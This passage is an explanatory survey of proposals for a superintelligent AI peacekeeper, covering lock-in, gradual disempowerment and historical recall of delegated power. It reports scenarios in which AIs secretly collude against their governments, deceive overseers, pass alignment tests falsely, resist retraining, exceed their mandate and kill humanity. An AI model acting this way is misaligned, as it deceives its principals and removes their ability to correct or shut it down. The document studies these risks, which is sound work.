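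Repeated votes help only if the objections change. If votes are held every ten years, and each is independent and has a 33 per cent chance of reaching consensus, the chance of at least one consensus in three votes is about 70 per cent. But if one power depends on the watchman for its security, it will probably object every time. The watchman could also influence every vote, since it would be better than any government at predicting what would happen without it.

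Letting four states out of five retire the watchman would make it much easier to correct mistakes, but it would expose the fifth state to whatever the others did next. The founders could reduce this danger by still requiring consensus to give the watchman new powers but only a majority to remove existing ones. A majority could not then turn the watchman into a weapon, though it could still remove the protection that a weaker state had relied on when it disarmed.

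### Whether a narrow remit prevents lock-in

Neyman responds to the worry about lock-in by arguing that the watchman would mostly keep the peace and leave questions such as how to divide up the universe for later, when people should be wiser and safer. Countries could even form a world government if they did so without coercion. Neyman thinks some versions of the rules might cause lock-in, but that careful founders could avoid them.

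Neyman accepts that China might not join the founding agreement unless it included an exception allowing China to invade Taiwan. Taiwan would then have no protection against the invasion it most feared. Because any change requires consensus, China could also block the exception's removal even if every other power came to regret it.

Another commenter argues that a ban on war affects every later negotiation. Today, states can go to war as a last resort, so they bargain with the likely outcome of a war in mind. Negotiators call the result each side can expect without a deal its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. If the watchman bans war, another fallback has to replace it, and the choice of fallback can determine what each side gets.

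Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100. If they fought, each would lose 20, and A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning the resource. War is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to B. A deal saves the 40 that the war would destroy. If the two states share this saving equally, A gets 70 and B gets 30.

Now suppose the watchman prevents the war. If B already holds the resource and the rules protect existing property, B can keep all 100. If nobody holds it and nobody may use it without a deal, both states get nothing if talks fail, so splitting the gains equally gives them 50 each.

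| If there is no deal | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| **The states fight** | 70 | 30 |
| **B keeps what it holds** | 0 | 100 |
| **Nobody may use the resource** | 50 | 50 |

In this example, the watchman never awards the resource to anyone, but its rules still determine the division. The commenter thinks existing property rights without war would be a reasonable default on Earth, but sees no similar default for unclaimed resources such as those in space. The founders might therefore have to settle some of the questions that Neyman hopes to postpone.

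Retiring the system raises the same problem. A state that does well under the default has a reason to veto any change, and the ban on war stops other states from using force to make it give way. The ban is a great benefit when the alternative is nuclear war, but it also leaves a people with a just complaint less leverage over a government that refuses to listen.

Others object to the power needed to enforce the rules. One commenter describes a global body with a monopoly on violence as "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". To do its job, it would have to limit access to space, monitor AI training, keep overwhelming military power and watch closely enough to stop any attempt to overthrow it. An AI that misread its instructions could use the same abilities to rule the world. A narrow remit restricts how the watchman should use these abilities but does not remove them. Neyman relies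 on alignment to keep the watchman within its remit, so the argument that it avoids lock-in depends on the assumption that it is aligned.

A later proposal, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), is more open about the danger. It would put a superintelligent watchman on every spacecraft sent to settle another star. Each watchman would permanently hold decisive power over its colony, to stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, causing enormous suffering or perhaps destroying the universe. Forethought accepts that this would be "a lock-in event", but argues that it may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe.

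Much of the case for such watchmen depends on distance. News of a crime in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive, so nobody could punish it in time. On Earth, governments can usually respond to an invasion after it has begun, and they mainly need to prevent attacks with weapons that could kill most people before anyone responded. The case is therefore stronger for a watchman that guards against engineered viruses and rival superintelligences than for one that oversees borders and negotiations.

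Both proposals face the same problem with updating their rules. Forethought warns that broad rules that are hard to change could block moral progress, while rules that are easy to change would let dangerous people alter them. It would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only a narrow code. It also suggests that watchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another.

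A fixed end date on Earth would reverse the effect of the veto. The watchman would retire unless every power agreed to renew it, so any one of them could end it by refusing. But rival states that expected the watchman to disappear in 2060 would each have a reason to prepare for war in the 2050s.

### Two watchmen, separate systems or persuasion alone

If the United States and China could not agree on a single system, Neyman suggests that each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one might oversee the rest of the world. Each side could then trust the system that protected it, and one watchman could keep working while engineers repaired the other. But if the American watchman tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan, the Chinese one might try to block it, and Neyman leaves open how they would settle this. The two systems would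 also have a reason to race to improve themselves, since the faster one could overpower the other.

Separate systems could instead divide the work by subject. For example, one could guard against biological weapons, another could stop the deployment of unsafe AI, and a third could mediate between governments. Governments could then retire the mediator without losing protection against biological weapons. The system that stopped unsafe AI would still be the hardest to remove, since it could prevent anyone from building an AI strong enough to challenge it.

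Neyman also considers dividing the work by function, with one system deciding what to do, another checking that the decision is within the rules, and a third carrying it out. This variant most directly addresses the problem of interpretation. If the system that makes decisions wrongly rejected a vote to retire it, the checking system could disagree and the system with the weapons could refuse to act. The check works only if the systems can disagree in practice, which is doubtful if their developers trained them in the same way or if they can secretly make deals with one another.

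The version easiest to reverse would have no weapons and would rely on diplomacy to prevent wars. Governments could ignore its advice or stop consulting it. But this means it could not stop a government determined to attack, so states would still have to arm against one another. It could help most where wars result from misunderstanding, by truthfully telling each side what the other was doing. However, a superintelligence that advised every government might still gain a great deal of power through persuasion.

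### Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*

Rival AIs secretly make such a deal in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. The United States and China replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system that enforces a treaty between them. Consensus-1 appears in both of the scenario's endings.

In the "slowdown" ending, an American company discovers that its best AI is misaligned and builds a safer line of systems. By July 2028 the United States has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, and China has a misaligned one, DeepCent-2, which the Chinese government trusts. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs agree on a division, then write a peace treaty to show the public. They design Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and their secret agreement. Safer-4 reports all of this to the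 White House, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the peace treaty.

Consensus-1 must put enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order and any attempt to retrain it. The AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with these under international monitoring. If one country broke the agreement when 30 per cent of its chips had been replaced, it would have to fight both its rival and the 30 per cent of its own systems already bound by the treaty. Once most of the chips had been replaced, neither country could attack the other without first defeating most of its own systems.

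This hardware solves the problem of trust between the states by making the agreement extremely difficult to reverse. China's leaders lose control because they cannot reverse an agreement that differs from the one they thought they were signing. In 2030 their AI systems sabotage the leaders' efforts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows. Countries then join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

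In the "race" ending, the American company continues to use its misaligned AI, and by 2029 both countries' superintelligences are misaligned. The two AIs propose Consensus-1 as a successor that wants both nations to flourish, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that it serves the AIs that designed it. In 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons. Humans have already lost most of their power by the time they accept it, since the scenario places their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. The treaty removes the remaining rivalry between the AIs, which humans might have exploited.

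In both endings, international monitors confirm that the two countries are installing the agreed system, but their checks do not show what the system will do. To address this weakness, Neyman asks for evidence that the watchman's developers trained it on the agreed rules and left no hidden way to control it. Neyman also has governments negotiate those rules with AI help, whereas the AIs in the scenario write the treaty and design its enforcer. But the protection would be weak if the governments relied on the same AIs to check the training. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders run tests on DeepCent-2, and the tests wrongly show that it is aligned.

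*AI 2027* is fiction, so it cannot show how likely any of this is. A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives the United States several leading AI companies instead of one and still ends with Consensus-1. Its author first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 served the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. The author does not know whether those problems reflect a feature of the world or a lack of imagination.

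In the sequel, Consensus-1 enforces a public arms-control treaty and a secret deal that gives two misaligned AIs three-quarters of space. The AI Futures Project gives three reasons why world leaders accept the treaty: they think it is much narrower than it is, they are far less intelligent than the AIs deceiving them, and they have few alternatives to war. A published charter would help with the first problem. The other two would be harder to avoid, because Neyman designed the night watchman for a moment when superintelligence is a year or two away at most and war seems possible. The AI Futures Project now prefers to avoid such a moment through a verified deal, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes as an attempt to keep "the whole thing reversible".

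## How an AI-run institution could become permanent

A badly designed AI peacekeeper might last much longer than human governments, few of which have lasted more than a few centuries. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted in October 2022, argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, so the argument does not depend on superintelligence.

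In one scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution, much like one created by a peacekeeping treaty, and give it the means to defend itself. To last, the institution has to keep an exact record of its goals, continue to act on them, and prevent anything from destroying it.

### Preserving the goals

Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have said about things they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds as well as texts. Whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for copying a human brain into software, could keep the founders themselves available for questions. Without it, the founders could discuss many borderline cases with an AI until it understood their charter, and then store the AI. If a cyberattack later closed a country's hospitals, the institution could start up the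 stored AI and ask whether the attack was an act of war. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Stored data decays because hardware occasionally flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. In reply to a reader's question, Finnveden assumed an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a figure for ordinary computer memory. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so a single bit would average about 5.5 errors over that period, and the chance of no errors is e^(−5.5), or about 0.4 per cent. Keeping several copies of each bit and regularly resetting them all to the majority value can correct these errors.

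Now suppose the computer keeps three copies and corrects them once a day. It loses the bit only if two copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 6.8 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years this adds up to about 1 in 4 billion. The table extends the calculation to five copies, and to a record of ten trillion bits, roughly the size of a large AI model.

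| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that corrupt it | Chance of corruption in a billion years | Expected corrupted bits out of ten trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% | Almost all |
| 3 | 2 | About 1 in 4 billion | About 2,500 |
| 5 | 3 | About 1 in 8 × 10¹⁹ | About 0.0000001 |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a fire could destroy every copy in a building at once. The institution would therefore also need copies on different continents. Redundancy would preserve any mistakes in the charter as reliably as the rest of it.

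### Acting on the goals

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that an institution could keep acting on its goals. They assume that developers can align an AI with a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They expect that, with enough time and effort, this will become easier than securing the loyalty of humans, who nearly always want other things too, such as status. Developers can test an AI in many simulated crises and may learn to read its internal computations. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AIs might end up ruling, so they do not expect politics to carry on as usual.

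An aligned AI's values might still change as it learns. Human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought that experience can alter, and an AI's values might be similar. If so, the institution could not protect them by copying a separate file of goals. It could instead reset its AIs often to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the evidence, and check whether they agreed. Less informed copies could also question the better informed ones to see whether new knowledge had changed their aims.

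Some argument might still lead the copies to disagree or doubt the original goals. A cautious enough institution could train simple AIs to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. It could even halt philosophy, or all technological progress, and impose the same halt on everyone else if it were powerful enough. A peacekeeper that protected its charter in this way would be very stable, but would also stop people from discovering what was wrong with the charter.

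### Preventing disruption

Natural disasters pose little threat to such an institution. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption would do most of its global harm by blocking sunlight for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power in the meantime. Human opponents and rival AIs are more dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that loyal AIs do all its essential work. Opponents therefore could not weaken it by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for preparations.

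Assigning an AI to watch each of the world's eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion in 2022, several times the output of the world economy. This assumes that each AI needs computing power comparable to a human brain, which then rented for about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the total would fall to $7 trillion, roughly 6 per cent of today's output. At historical rates of decline, between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, this would take 8 to 26 years.

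Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to control extremely destructive weapons and stop opponents from building a rival civilisation in space. It might also have to ban AIs more capable than its own, since it could not supervise them reliably. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when one system holds so much power.

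Two countries could do something similar without a world authority, through a treaty that binds all their military and police AIs, much as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. MacAskill notes that each side would have to verify the other's AIs, which requires understanding how AIs work internally much better than researchers do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country could bind itself alone, for example by irrevocably committing to retaliate against an attack even if retaliation would harm it.

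### What ended past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have ended past regimes and argue that AI could remove or weaken each. Foreign intervention is the most obvious. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also undermine a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people abroad were visibly richer and happier. A worldwide authority would face neither threat, which is one reason Bostrom worries about a bad singleton.

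Ageing and death force regimes to find new leaders, who may have different ideas. Caplan considers this turnover by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An AI does not age, and backup copies would protect it from accidents and assassins. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is unclear how much ageing matters, however. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that most lose power for other reasons.

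Social and technological change can favour new values. Farming brought larger groups of people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, while the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a new invention could help a powerless group overtake an already dominant institution with unlimited loyal AIs. But they acknowledge that an institution might be unable to keep its power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone all at once. If new technology led people to want a different institution, it would have to give up one of these aims. A peacekeeper would face this choice if the governments it served came to want it gone.

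Rebellions usually succeed when soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If aligned AIs did these jobs, none would change sides, and rebels would face overwhelming force. This would also remove a protection against abuse, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Finnveden and colleagues do not present the list as complete. The list shows that the collapse of past regimes is weak evidence that AI-run ones would collapse too, but an AI-run institution could still fail for a reason no earlier regime faced.

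### How long, and how likely

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay the same on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and progress. To last trillions of years, it would need space travel and the luck not to meet a stronger alien civilisation. Apart from that danger, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. On alignment and drift, they know of no convincing objection to total stability but cannot rule out every possible cause of change.

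Their claims are about what is feasible, and they do not argue that anyone will build such an institution. They accept that almost nobody may want one whose goals its founders could not later change. They also say that stability might arise by default, without great effort, once people stopped ageing and had invented all the major technologies.

MacAskill argues that lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely to begin within the lifetimes of people alive today. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the long-term future will be. One reason is that a regime does not have to secure itself forever at the start. Its leaders could use ten safe years to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty to prepare for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

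Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, is 0.95 to the 17th power, which is about 42 per cent. If every period lasted ten years, its chance of surviving that long would be practically zero. The difference arises because the regime roughly halves its yearly risk of losing power from one period to the next. A peacekeeper with a twenty-year mandate could become permanent in the same way if it used each term to make its hold on power more secure in the next.

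### Dependence without resistance

A peacekeeper that was entirely willing to shut down could also become permanent if people could no longer manage without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how humans could lose control of society even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. A state that relied on AI for its income, administration and security would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue while politicians depended on AI to draft and explain the laws.

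Under an AI peacekeeper, states would have little reason to train their own generals, weapons inspectors and negotiators. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work, which makes that outcome more likely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) adds that learners would have fewer successful people to imitate, and describes a collapse in human productivity as an extreme scenario, not a forecast. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that automation also erodes the expertise people need to check AI's work. It proposes tools that would condense an AI's behaviour into signals experts can follow, and new forms of training to replace the junior jobs in which experts used to learn.

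Even if every government saw the danger, they might not pay to avoid it. Suppose a human inspectorate to check the AI costs $20 billion a year, and each of five powers would gain $10 billion a year from it. Together they would gain $50 billion, so the inspectorate is worth keeping. But no power gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. The states delegated peacekeeping to the AI because they could not solve problems like this one themselves, but they could not safely let the AI solve a problem that concerns its own oversight.

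Rebuilding the inspectorate later would be harder. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a threshold below which human institutions do not recover their abilities, because a rational institution would not spend money on people who compete with highly optimised AI systems. The argument is strongest if institutions consider only how well the work gets done today. A government that also valued its independence might accept less capable human inspectors for a generation.

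Governments would also learn about the peacekeeper's performance mainly from the peacekeeper. Suppose it reports that it prevented four invasions last year. Without their own intelligence services, governments could not tell whether those armies had been preparing to attack. They also could not compare their situation with that of a region without a peacekeeper, because no such region would exist. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who review AI decisions may need more AI to do it. Even an honest peacekeeper could overestimate how much the world needed it, and governments might keep it because they relied on that estimate.

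*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that humans have leverage over an AI if it needs something from them or if they can penalize it, and that both sources of leverage shrink as the AI becomes more capable. People are then better off only if the AI remains sufficiently aligned with them. A legal right to dismiss the peacekeeper would not restore their leverage if they had no fallback ready and could not cope with the consequences.

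Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, and researchers could track how many important decisions AI makes. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that accept them give up some of AI's benefits and so have a reason to evade the limits.

### What might break the order

In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of human influence leads to further losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out how people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, which could stall or reverse the process or lead to open conflict. This is a good objection for the early years, when AI systems still depend on human workers and soldiers, but it is weaker once that dependence has ended. People might also see little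 reason to resist a peacekeeper that had prevented war for as long as they could remember.

A more technical objection is that the AI's goals could drift. The surest way to prevent this is for the AI to stop learning, but a peacekeeper that has to stay ahead of rival AIs can do that only if it also stops them from improving. Otherwise it has to keep replacing itself with more capable versions, each checked by an older one. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each improvement small and having many fast copies of the old AI check the new one.

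Majority votes among copies offer less protection when the copies drift for the same reason. If nine copies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most have drifted is only about 0.09 per cent. But if one new idea affects all nine in the same way, the chance remains 10 per cent. The institution would therefore have to vary what each copy learns.

An institution's values could also drift for a more hopeful reason. Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions reasoning freely about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, whatever values they began with. If so, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could preserve their founders' values forever.

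In either case, drift would not return power to humans, because a peacekeeper whose goals had changed would still control its weapons and surveillance. The objection therefore gives much more reason to doubt that the founders' values would be permanent than to doubt that the AI's rule would be.

Competition could prevent both kinds of permanence if several powers kept AIs of similar strength, because the institution would then lack the dominance the argument depends on. But a peacekeeping treaty would create that dominance deliberately. MacAskill adds that even competing powers could become fixed in place if technology made defence much easier than attack.

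Unforeseen shocks are harder to assess because nobody can list them in advance. In reply to people who expect history's turmoil to continue, MacAskill points out that a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that turmoil can end, but it gives no evidence that human history has a stable state to settle into.

### Postponing the lasting decisions

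The founders of an institution that could become permanent might try to use it only to end an immediate danger. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022) argues that they should then leave the larger questions about the future to a process that allows for moral progress. Soares believes that a small group will probably have to stop others from destroying the world with AI, because no competent worldwide body exists to do it. But Soares thinks a modern society that fixed its morals forever would cause a tragedy similar to the one the Romans would have caused by fixing theirs 2,000 years ago.

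Soares thinks much of the problem disappears if people end the danger, and the time pressure that comes with it, before they make any lasting decisions. A peacekeeper with a limited mandate could serve this purpose. However, whoever ends the danger can also extend the mandate, and can always cite some remaining threat as a reason. People would also grow more dependent on the peacekeeper in the meantime, and postponing the lasting decisions helps only if people can still make them later.

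One commenter on the essay thinks that it is dangerous to plan for a small group to take such a step, and that states may still have time to negotiate. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and states signed the convention in 1972. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. A defender of the essay replies that there may be only one to five years between the first AI that matches top scientists and the point when no human can keep up. A treaty as quick as New START might be finished within five years but not within one, so the dispute depends heavily on how fast AI progresses and how early negotiations begin.

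Another commenter sees a conflict in the goal of keeping the future open, because an open future could include torture. Ruling out torture forever would require at least one lasting decision. A possible compromise is an institution of the kind described earlier, whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could prevent revolutions and still let the population change it by voting. Its founders would fix the procedure for change rather than the policies. Without independent information and a workable alternative, voters would be unable to correct the institution in practice.

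## Delegated power in human institutions and how it was taken back

Societies have often given power to unelected people, and have sometimes had to take it back. Their experience is useful evidence about an AI peacekeeper, although none of these delegates was much more intelligent than the people who appointed them. Rost argues that this similarity matters a great deal because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental ability, which Rost calls cognitive comparability. Nobody has needed to state the assumption because it has always been true.

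### Rost's six tests

Rost takes six tests from political theory and AI safety research. Each is a necessary condition, so a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost tries each test on an existing arrangement before applying all six to a superintelligent authority.

| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A secret formula in criminal sentencing | Fails; needs new political theory |
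| **Accountability** | Does it have to explain itself, and can others penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| **Corrigibility** | Can people correct it or shut it down with the abilities they have? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| **Non-domination** | Can the governed contest and control its power over them? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
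| **Subsidiarity** | Does it hold only the powers that lower levels cannot use effectively? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better design might repair it |
| **Institutional resilience** | Could the wider system cope if it failed? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might repair it |

Existing checks on delegated power can fall short. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept the formula secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and left the sentence to the judge. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on the right to strike. Their objections obliged the European Commission only to review the draft. The Commission withdrew it, but said it had done so because governments did not support the law.

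Rost imagines a superintelligence whose constitution confines it to one field, such as checking compliance with treaties, while governments keep all other powers. Humans may suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate ends unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. As written, this arrangement is much easier to reverse than Neyman's night watchman, which a single power could keep in place by refusing consent. Rost still finds four failures that do not depend on how engineers build the system.

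The legitimacy failure concerns public reason, the idea that a government must justify its power in terms that all citizens can assess. COMPAS was opaque because its workings were a trade secret, so disclosure would have solved much of the problem. But humans might be unable to understand a superintelligence's reasoning even if engineers could show every step. Rost accepts that this failure would become an ordinary technical problem if better tools could make the reasoning understandable.

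The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. The usual remedy for domination by an institution is to reform it or replace its officials. Rost argues that this does not work when the domination comes from a gap in ability between the two parties.

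Subsidiarity fails if the AI's mandate gradually widens. Legislatures that see the AI doing well may vote to give it more work. In a crisis, the AI may act outside its mandate and receive approval afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries between fields are also vague, and an AI that is good at finding connections between problems can nearly always find a reason to cross those boundaries. A single system that does all the coordinating also undermines resilience, because its breakdown affects everyone at once.

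Rost thinks institutional design could repair these last two failures, of subsidiarity and resilience. Independent reviewers could enforce written limits on the mandate, and several AIs could check one another. But the reviewers would have to recognise when the AI had crossed a limit, and the AIs might make a secret deal, as they do in *AI 2027*.

A superintelligence could also fail on accountability and corrigibility, which are not among the four structural failures. Rost classifies them as dependent on technical progress, and no one has shown how to make that progress for a system this capable. Rost also expects checks that now work separately to fail together. If three independent checks on a central bank each miss an abuse 30 per cent of the time, all three miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same ability to understand the delegate, and that ability is lacking,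 the chance that all three miss the abuse could be as high as 30 per cent.

One objection is that any agent defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions perform differently on these tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass. Someone who judges governments only by their results could still reject the legitimacy test. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government, but points out that people would need an independent way to measure the results.

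### The Roman dictatorship

In an emergency, one of the two consuls who led the Roman Republic could name a dictator, who took command to carry out a specific task and then resigned. The best-known example is Cincinnatus, who is said to have ended a military crisis in 458 BC within sixteen days and resigned immediately.

Appian's *Civil Wars* gives the Roman dictatorship a six-month limit. The historian Mark Wilson doubts that this was a general rule. *Dictator* (2022), a review of Wilson's book, reports that some dictators served longer and that the lasting custom was to resign once the task was complete. In 66 known cases, only one dictator tried to stay beyond his mandate.

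Wilson attributes this record to the dictator's isolation. Until the first century BC, dictators could not count on an army loyal to them personally, although the reviewer thinks this is open to debate. Machiavelli, in *That the authority of the dictator did good and not harm*, credits the office's short term and limited powers. A dictator could punish without appeal but could not abolish the senate or change the constitution.

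In *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*, Machiavelli contrasts the dictators with the Decemvirs, ten men chosen in the fifth century BC to write new laws. The Romans gave them full authority and suspended the consuls and the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens. In their second year the Ten became tyrants. Soldiers then mutinied and joined the other commoners on a hill outside the city, where they stayed until the Ten resigned. Although the Romans had removed the official checks on the Ten, the Ten still needed soldiers to obey them.

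By the first century BC, some Roman armies were more loyal to their generals than to the state. In 88 BC the general Sulla marched on Rome with six legions after his rivals tried to give his command to someone else. Appian writes that all but one of his senior officers left him rather than attack their own country, but the soldiers followed because they feared missing a profitable war in the east. After winning a later civil war, Sulla revived the dictatorship, which nobody had held for about 120 years, and took it without a time limit.

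Sulla gave up the dictatorship voluntarily in 79 BC, even though 120,000 of his veterans were living in Italy by Appian's count. Julius Caesar became dictator without a time limit in 44 BC and did not resign, and conspirators killed him within two months. Mark Antony then abolished the office, but this did not bring the Republic back. When Romans offered Augustus the dictatorship in 22 BC, he refused it because he already had other ways to rule.

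If Cincinnatus had stayed in office past his term, he would have faced the senate, the consuls and an army of citizens. No one could remove Sulla, so the Republic got its power back only because he chose to return it. This suggests that an expiry date on an AI peacekeeper's authority would offer little protection by itself.

### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. EUR-Lex's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) makes stable prices the bank's main objective and forbids it to take instructions from any government. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss a member of the bank's executive board, and only if the bank's own governing bodies ask it to.

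Changing this mandate means changing the EU's treaties. EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties* explains that every member state must agree to an amendment and ratify it. If four-fifths have ratified it after two years and others are having difficulty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* refers the matter to the heads of government but does not let the majority overrule the rest. Ireland's voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, and it took effect only after they approved it in a second vote.

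The ECB is therefore a real example of the consensus rule that Neyman proposes for the night watchman. But governments can replace the people who interpret the mandate even when they cannot change its words. Board members serve a single eight-year term, and a qualified majority of governments chooses their successors, so no one state can block the choice. Rost notes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the delegate is not a person. Installing a new version of an AI would be similar only if humans, rather than the old version, decided what the new one was like.

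The ECB's role has grown even though its mandate is fixed. Garicano (2026), in *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, argues that its emergency tools become permanent and that issues affecting prices, such as climate change, become mandates of their own. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, sees its growth in authority more favourably. The Asset's *ECB head urges central banks to safeguard independence* reports her view that the treaties gave the bank independence, while crises gave it the authority to use that independence effectively. Both accounts fit Rost's warning that a delegate can gain power by handling emergencies, without any change to its charter.

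Making a delegate easier to control has its own dangers. The United States Congress can change the Federal Reserve's mandate by passing an ordinary law. Schnabel, a member of the ECB's board, cites the outgoing Federal Reserve chair's complaint of "legal attacks" in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* (2026) and warns that political attacks can do lasting damage. The problem would be worse for a peacekeeper, since a state planning a war would have a strong reason to pressure it.

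Greece's experience in 2015 shows how hard it is for a country to defy an institution to which it has delegated power when it has no alternative. Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum. But the banks had shut, the ECB had limited their emergency funding, and the country had no currency of its own. The government accepted strict terms about a week later.

### Britain's exit from the European Union

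Britain had kept the pound, which made leaving the EU much easier than it would have been for Greece. Britain also had its own government, courts, police and army. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union allows any member to leave without the others' permission, so the consensus rule for amending the treaties did not apply. The EU could bargain over the terms, but it had no army to force Britain to stay.

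Leaving was still slow and expensive. Britons voted to leave in June 2016, and the country formally left in January 2020, but most EU rules applied until the end of that year. The House of Commons rejected the exit agreement three times, and two prime ministers resigned. Britain's official forecasters assume that productivity will be about 4 per cent lower in the long run than if the country had stayed.

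British officials knew EU law well because they had helped to write it during more than forty years of membership. Parliament copied most of it into British law so that companies and courts would not suddenly be without rules. Trade was more difficult because the EU had negotiated trade agreements for all its members, which left Britain with few experienced negotiators. In 2017 it recruited a New Zealander as its chief adviser on trade negotiations.

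The founders of a peacekeeping AI could not easily copy Article 50, because a state that left could then arm itself. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The EU kept operating for its other members after Britain left, but a state that wanted to escape a worldwide peacekeeper might have to persuade the other powers to shut it down for everyone.

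### What made recall possible

These cases suggest four conditions that help people take power back: rival centres of power, skills they have kept, an understanding of what the delegate is doing, and a delegate made up of people who can refuse orders.

A peacekeeping AI's mandate, more than its intelligence, would lead it to remove rival centres of power, because it would have to stop anyone from building a force that could resist it. Parliaments and courts might survive, but they could not make the AI obey them.

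People would lose their skills more slowly, through the dependence described in "How an AI-run institution could become permanent". Britain's shortage of trade negotiators shows that this can happen even when the delegate is no cleverer than its members. Britain could recruit abroad, but a world that had left all its peacekeeping to one AI would have nowhere else to recruit. Founders could protect skills more easily than the other three conditions, by paying people to keep practising.

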